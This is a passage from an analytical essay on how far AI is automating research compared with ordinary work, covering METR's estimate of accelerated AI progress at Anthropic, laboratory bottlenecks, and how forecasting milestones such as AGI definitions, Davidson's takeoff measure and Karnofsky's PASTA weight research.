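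The estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, on which AI may improve faster than on the rest of research. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster by comparison. And the result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Without the newest of them, the estimate is about 1.7-fold, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

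METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's control over the public report is a more serious limit. It could remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR also estimated how fast the models were improving, not how much of the work Claude leads, so its result doesn't confirm the 26 percent figure.

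### Programming and other desk research

Programmers use the same AI tools in research and in ordinary work. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* cites 2025 data from Anthropic in which coding made up 36 percent of use on its consumer site and about 44 percent of use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Information technology professionals hold about 3 percent of jobs in OECD countries, so coding's share of Claude use is more than ten times their share of employment, although people in other jobs also write code.

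Some of this coding counts as R&D in official statistics, and the rest is routine work such as keeping websites and payroll systems running. An AI model that can find a bug in an experiment's code can usually find one in an invoicing system, so software research and routine programming will probably be automated at about the same time.

Clerical work is also highly exposed. When Anthropic allowed for Claude's failures and for the importance of each task, it found that Claude could do a large part of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, among others. In the same research, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. That tends to make ordinary office work easier to automate than research, since entering a form takes minutes and a research project can take years. Companies can partly get around this by splitting projects into short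 tasks, but someone still has to decide how to split them and whether the pieces fit together.

Evidence on desk research outside AI and software consists mostly of individual experience. Huiyu Li, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, told Benjamin Jones that she now has AI agents check that her papers match her code, which AI could not do for her before. She added that she is often the bottleneck herself, and Jones said the same of his own work. His description of a typical economics project suggests why. An economist chooses a question, looks for data, finds flaws in them, looks for other data, and then tries to find weaknesses in the result. AI can help at nearly every step, but a mistake at any one of them can ruin the paper, and checking takes time. Two economists' impressions can't establish how far AI has advanced in economics or in other fields, such as history and mathematics.

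### Laboratory research

Laboratory work is further from automation. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes two AI systems that suggest hypotheses and analyse data, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. They did in hours what would typically take a research team weeks or months, and Robin identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. But Blekhman argues that those steps don't determine how quickly most biomedical research progresses.

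A research grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Recruiting patients for a clinical study can take years. Mice take many months to breed and, for some diseases, have to grow old before an experiment shows anything. Ethics committees, peer review and legal agreements between universities add further delays. If reading and forming hypotheses take up 5 percent of a four-year project, doing them a hundred times faster saves only about ten weeks.

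The 5 percent figure is Blekhman's illustration, not a measurement. Some of the delays apply mainly to universities. Businesses carry out most American R&D, and a drug company doesn't wait for a grant committee before each project, though it still has to breed mice and recruit patients.

Blekhman gives an example of a company shortening the physical work. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To make the others fast enough, the company built its own animal facility, got its experimental procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. It is now hiring engineers to add robots. Capable shortened the wait for results by reorganising the laboratory, though AI may have made the investments worthwhile, since fast testing is more valuable when new designs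 are easy to produce.

### The order so far

Among the kinds of research covered here, the evidence is strongest for AI research. An outside group found that progress there has sped up and attributed most of the speedup to AI. AI's effects on the wider economy are still hard to see. Blekhman cites a study in which about 90 percent of firms reported no measurable effect of AI on their productivity over the past three years. However, those reports come from executives, and a firm can use AI heavily without measuring what it gains.

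The contrast could reflect who has the best AI more than which work is easiest to automate. AI companies' staff use models that nobody else can buy, and use them in amounts that few other employers would pay for. Comparing teams within one company avoids most of this problem. At OpenAI, the use of coding agents is growing faster among researchers than on other teams. This modestly supports the view that AI research is automated early, but OpenAI published no comparison of how much the teams use the agents or gain from them, and researchers may be keener to try new tools.

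The record partly contradicts Erdil and Barnett's forecast that waves of disruptive automation would spread across the labour market before AI greatly accelerated science and technology. At Anthropic, progress in AI appears to have doubled while most firms still noticed little effect on productivity. But their forecast was about medicine, technology and economic growth more than scores on AI tests, and the delays in laboratories are much as they described.

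Their main prediction is about which jobs AI will take over completely, which the evidence doesn't yet settle. Anthropic hasn't reported any AI research done without human involvement, and OpenAI's agents still need people to steer them. For now, AI seems to be helping AI researchers and programmers before most other workers. Laboratory scientists get help with reading and analysis but do most of the physical work themselves. If AI takes over the rest of AI research before it can run a laboratory, it could replace a small group of desk workers first and most other researchers much later.

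## What each automation milestone would and would not show

Forecasting when AI will change the economy requires choosing an event to forecast. Some commonly used events can't happen until AI can do every part of a scientist's job, while others could happen with people still doing all the science.

### Doing every task

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define this as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ask respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

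"Every task" includes research, so AI can't reach this milestone while people are still better at any part of research. But the definition gives research no special weight, so the milestone would also remain unmet if AI did all scientific research but people were still better at cutting hair.

The survey has a separate question about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents expect this much later than the automation of all tasks, though the two sound nearly the same. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest survey, from December 2024, they gave a 50 percent chance of automating all tasks by 2042 and all occupations by 2098. Grace and her co-authors found an even larger gap in 2023 and don't know what causes it. One possible reason is that the occupation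 question first asks people to think of a job that machines would be among the last to take over.

The survey's forecasts also depend on how it asks for dates. In 2023, respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. A ten-year difference between two published forecasts may therefore reflect only how the questions were asked.

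### Doing most tasks

OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't list that work or specify how to measure its value. If "most" means work that earns more than half of all wages, research's 3 or 4 percent would matter only when AI's total was already close to half. Multiplying research's share by the ratio of its social to private returns, as measured among American firms, would raise it to about 12 percent, but AI could still pass the halfway point without doing any research.

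Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about machines that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This standard counts professions instead of wages, so the weight it gives research depends on how many separate professions scientists are divided into.

A more recent definition, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, is that AGI is AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, with a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2034. R&D staff hold 1.6 percent of jobs in the average OECD country. If 40 percent of jobs are knowledge work, research makes up about 4 percent of those, so AI could meet this definition without being able to do any research jobs. Research's share would be even smaller worldwide. Charles Jones estimates, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *One Cold Link*, that only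 one or two people in a thousand are researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record, avoids this problem by setting a threshold for each occupation. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. If this happens before 2100, the median expert expects it by 2050. AI would have to meet the threshold separately for economists, mathematicians and AI researchers. Laboratory scientists might not be included, because so much of their work is physical.

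A footnote to the same survey describes the milestone more loosely, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so research could again be among the exceptions. The full definition also allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. An American firm pays about $200,000 a year for a full-time R&D worker, so an AI replacement could cost $1 million a year and still qualify. Few firms would buy it at that price unless it did much better work.

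### From 20 to 100 percent

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) measures how suddenly AI's abilities would arrive by asking how long AI will take to go from being able to "readily automate" 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020.

"Readily" means organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they prioritised them. "Automate" means there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. Cognitive tasks include all desk work and the thinking parts of physical jobs, such as a plumber interpreting what he sees under a sink.

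Davidson admits that 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles could be enough to reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent the economy might already be changing dramatically. He estimates the value of 20 percent as a fifth of the world's pay for human labour, or about 10 trillion dollars a year, so in practice he weights tasks by wages. If half of all wages pay for cognitive tasks and all research is cognitive, research makes up about 7 percent of his measure, and AI could pass 20 percent without automating any of it.

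Davidson also reports a separate measure for research on AI software and hardware. In his simulations, the median time from 20 to 100 percent is 2.9 years for the whole economy and 4.3 years for this research. The research figure is longer mainly because AI research reaches 20 percent earlier. Davidson thinks it may be easier to automate than other work, so by the time AI can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks, it might already be able to do 40 percent of those in AI research. A forecaster watching the research measure would get more warning of the same acceleration. His model has no similar measure for medicine, energy or other fields, because it leaves out the automation of research in general.

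### Speeding up science, or changing the world

Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, published on his blog Cold Takes, uses the automation of research itself as the milestone. It describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which is AI that could take over practically all the human work needed to speed up progress in science and technology. This milestone depends almost entirely on research, but its definition is wider than official R&D. It also includes the work of an electrician who wires a laboratory or a manager who runs a trial, if progress depends on them.

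The definition doesn't require science to go any faster. A system that did everything scientists do at the same pace and cost would automate the work but hardly affect progress, though a thousand cheap copies of it might have an enormous effect.

Karnofsky uses PASTA to forecast "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that brings about a qualitatively different future, as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. This definition doesn't depend on which tasks are automated, so it applies equally well whether the change comes from automated laboratories or offices. But nobody can be sure the milestone has arrived until the change is well under way. Davidson considered a more exact version, the time for world growth to rise from 5 to 30 percent a year. He rejected it because AI's abilities could improve explosively while bottlenecks held back GDP.

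### How GDPval chooses its occupations

Benchmarks face the same problem as definitions, since someone has to choose the tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose 44 occupations for a test of "economically valuable" work. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US GDP, then took the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

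The 44 occupations together earn about 3 trillion dollars a year, or 68 billion each on average. American research pay is 500 to 700 billion dollars a year, so if research were a single occupation, it would earn seven to ten times as much as the average occupation listed. But official job classifications split research among many small scientific occupations, each of which is compared separately with large office occupations for inclusion on the list. Engineers and programmers who do research can be included only under their general job titles.

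The benchmark has 30 tasks for each occupation, each taking a professional seven hours on average. Experts compare AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which. In the original tests, the best model's work was as good or better in 47.6 percent of cases, and AI has improved a great deal since. Even a perfect score would leave much of research untested. Each task comes with full instructions and the files it needs, so the benchmark doesn't test deciding what is worth investigating or dropping it when the data turn out to be bad. It also leaves out physical work and tasks that involve talking to other people.

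### Ordinary work or research: two cases

If AI doubles productivity in ordinary tasks that account for 30 percent of wages, Hulten's theorem implies that output rises immediately by 13 percent and then grows at its old rate. If AI instead doubles research effort and changes nothing else, the semi-endogenous growth model with λ = 1 and β = 3 gives the figures in the last column.

| Time since the change | Ordinary tasks double | Research doubles |
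|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +13% | +1% |
| 10 years | +13% | +8% |
| 20 years | +13% | +13% |
| 30 years | +13% | +17% |
| In the end | +13% | +26% |

Research overtakes ordinary work after about 20 years and eventually adds twice as much. Yet if each doubling counts as AI taking over the tasks, a wage-weighted index rises by 30 points for ordinary work and only 3 for research.

The index ranks the two cases correctly for a politician with a five-year term, but incorrectly over a few decades. How many decades depends on the assumptions.

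| Change to the calculation | Years until research overtakes |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| More duplicated research (λ = 0.5, β = 1.5) | 46 |
| Higher productivity in ordinary work also attracts new capital | 47 |
| Comparing the total gains so far, instead of one year's | 47 |

The third row multiplies the gain from ordinary work by 1.5, as the OECD economists did, raising it from 13 percent to 21 percent. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because the figures for research already include the investment that new ideas attract.

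The gain from research might also never overtake the 13 percent gain it is compared with. It would end up slightly lower if research caused only half of the past growth that the model attributes to it, and much lower if only the United States doubled its research effort.

### Weighting by elasticities

One possible remedy is to weight each kind of work by how strongly output responds to it. In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett give an elasticity of 0.6 for ordinary labour. Their figures imply about 0.12 for research, or 0.3 if research causes all growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Research's weight in the index would then be

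0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.6) = 17 percent, or 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6) = 33 percent.

Wages give it about 5 percent, using Erdil and Barnett's ratio of 20 to 1, and 3 or 4 percent on official statistics.

| What AI can do | Wage weights | Research elasticity 0.12 | Research elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research and nothing else | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| Half of ordinary work and no research | 48% | 42% | 33% |
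| A fifth of ordinary work and all research | 24% | 33% | 47% |

With the higher elasticity, automating all research counts as much as automating half of everything else. A forecaster who set a milestone at 45 percent would say it had been reached in the second row under wage weights, but in the third row under the 0.3 weights.

However, the index combines the immediate effect of ordinary work with the long-run effect of research. In the growth model with λ = 1, a small increase in research has only 26 percent of its long-run effect after ten years, and 59 percent after thirty. Applying these percentages to both elasticities gives research a different weight at each horizon.

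| Horizon | Research's weight |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 10 years | 5% to 11% |
| 30 years | 11% to 23% |
| Long run | 17% to 33% |

Over ten years, the lower estimate is about the same as research's share of wages, so a wage-weighted index is a reasonable guide to the next decade for someone who accepts Erdil and Barnett's view of research. Someone who thinks research causes all TFP growth should give research about twice as much weight as the index does, even over ten years.

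The weights have other problems. An elasticity describes the effect of a small change, and full automation is a large one. The 0.3 also includes the effect of laboratories. Most importantly, economists disagree about the elasticities because they disagree about how much research matters, so anyone who builds the index has to take a side, whereas wages can be taken from payrolls. Publishing the share of research that AI does next to its share of other work, as Davidson does for software and hardware research, would be more informative and would let readers apply their own weights.

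### Missing a change, or announcing one too soon

A milestone can mislead forecasters because AI may reach it before doing any research, or may do all research without reaching it.

| Milestone | Could AI reach it without doing research? | Could AI do all research without reaching it? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | No | Yes |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, full definition) | Not without desk research | Yes |
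| AGI (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes |
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs (Astral Codex Ten) | Yes | Yes |
| 20% of cognitive tasks (Davidson) | Yes | Yes |
| PASTA (Karnofsky) | No | Only if progress needs work outside research |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Yes, if other automation changes enough | Yes, if the effects are small or slow |

A "yes" in the last column matters most to people who want early warning. A low count of automated tasks, or of the wages paid for them, could badly understate AI's importance.

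Growth may not speed up when AI passes a milestone, because many of these definitions describe what AI could do, and employers may take years to use it. Astral Codex Ten calls the time between AI being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and doing half of them the "diffusion gap". The post gives a 25 percent chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it lasts less than ten. For comparison, personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most.

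Even wide use may not change output much. Suppose AI actually does half of all work, measured by wages, but costs only 5 percent less than the people it replaces. With labour at 60 percent of output, the gain is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.015,

or 1.5 percent, once. This would be an enormous change for the workers and would hardly show in GDP. If costs later fell by half, the gain would be far larger, although the index would not move, because AI was already doing the work. An index of automated tasks needs a companion figure for the cost saving.

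### When a research milestone misleads

Karnofsky's milestone, PASTA, avoids the problem of research's small weight, but a headline about "automated research" can refer either to it or to a narrower milestone. PASTA includes the search for new medicines and materials. Anthropic's figure for the work that Claude leads and OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by 2028 are both about AI research, which accounts for less than 1 percent of American wages. Automating AI research might speed up every other field if better AI can also run laboratories and design machines, or it might mainly produce better software.

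Karnofsky considers bottlenecks the weakest point in his argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he asks what would happen if AI could automate only 99 percent of what scientific progress needs.

How much automating 99 percent of research tasks would speed up progress depends on whether people can speed up the last 1 percent. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinitely capable machines that took over 99 percent of human research tasks could make progress up to 22,500 times as fast, because the laboratory could move everyone to the remaining tasks. But some tasks, such as waiting for a mouse to age, take just as long however many people are assigned to them, so the number of tasks left can be a poor guide to the delay they cause. If the last 1 percent of tasks takes up a fifth of a project's time and nothing can shorten it, the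 project can go at most five times as fast.

The significance of automating a given fraction of research tasks also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In another passage that Karnofsky quotes, Charles Jones describes a simple model in which growth becomes infinite once the automated fraction equals β, which measures how quickly this happens. If β is 0.5, as one measure based on patents implies, automating half of the tasks would be enough. If β is 3, even full automation of research would not produce infinite growth. The model assumes that each task's share of research costs stays constant. With stronger bottlenecks, partial automation would increase growth less.

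Finally, a research milestone would show very little about employment. American firms employ the equivalent of 1.95 million full-time R&D staff, about 1.2 percent of the country's workers. If AI replaced them all next year, unemployment could rise about as much as it does in a mild recession. A government planning for mass unemployment should track automation in the shops, offices and warehouses where most people work.

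### Why 100 percent is different

If a milestone requires AI to do 100 percent of tasks, it doesn't matter how anyone weights them. The weights always add up to 100 percent, whether they come from wages, elasticities or a simple count. Below that, AI can reach a threshold of T without any research if research's weight is no more than

100 percent − T.

If research has a weight of 3.5 percent, AI can reach any automation threshold up to 96.5 percent without automating any research. With elasticity weights of 17 to 33 percent, the highest threshold it can reach this way is between 67 and 83 percent.

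There is also an economic reason to treat 100 percent separately, which is that any essential tasks people still do limit output. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive machines doing 95 percent of tasks make the economy 3.6 times as large. By the same formula, 99 percent makes it about seven times as large, and at 100 percent the limit disappears. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that many models predict growth of 20 percent a year or more when AI can do every task, and some predict infinite output.

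The 100 percent threshold removes the disagreement over weights, but it may come long after the change that matters, since AI could transform medicine while people still do some jobs better. Its exact wording also matters, because "all cognitive tasks" leaves out physical labour. Capital would remain scarce too. Davidson makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AI workers with no additional machinery would make world output only about six times as large, although hardware research could progress a hundred times as fast.

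AI researchers don't expect the effects to follow immediately either. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 80 percent within 30 years. Respondents also assessed an argument that AI doing nearly all R&D could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

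### Choosing a milestone for a question

| Question | Most useful measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much of workers' pay is exposed? | Wages paid for tasks that AI can do cheaply | Leaves out new jobs |
| How much will output rise in the next few years? | Wage share of tasks that AI does, times the cost saving | Leaves out spillovers and new ideas |
| Will growth be faster in 10 to 30 years? | Speed of research in several large fields | Output responds late |
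| Is AI speeding up its own development? | Pace of AI progress for a given amount of computing power | The gains may stay within software |
| When could the economy run without human labour? | All tasks, including physical ones | May come long after other large changes |
| Has AI already transformed the economy? | Growth of output per person | Known only afterwards |

For the two questions about research, the speed of progress is a more useful measure than the fraction of tasks that AI does. An evaluator can ask how much longer the latest advance would have taken without AI, as METR in effect did at Anthropic. This avoids having to weight each research task, and it accounts for bottlenecks, because they slow progress. Drug development would need different data, such as the time from choosing a target to finishing a trial.

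Erdil and Barnett would put the first two rows ahead of the rest. They think AI's ordinary abilities, such as operating commercial software, will probably be more important to track than its performance in research. They also expect several waves of job losses before AI transforms medicine or growth, which would make a wage-weighted measure a good early warning. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey seem to expect a similar order, since in the survey's combined forecasts truck drivers and shop assistants become automatable before AI researchers do.

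If that order is right, a forecaster who follows a wage-weighted measure will miss little. Tracking research separately takes little effort, and it would show early on if the order were the reverse.
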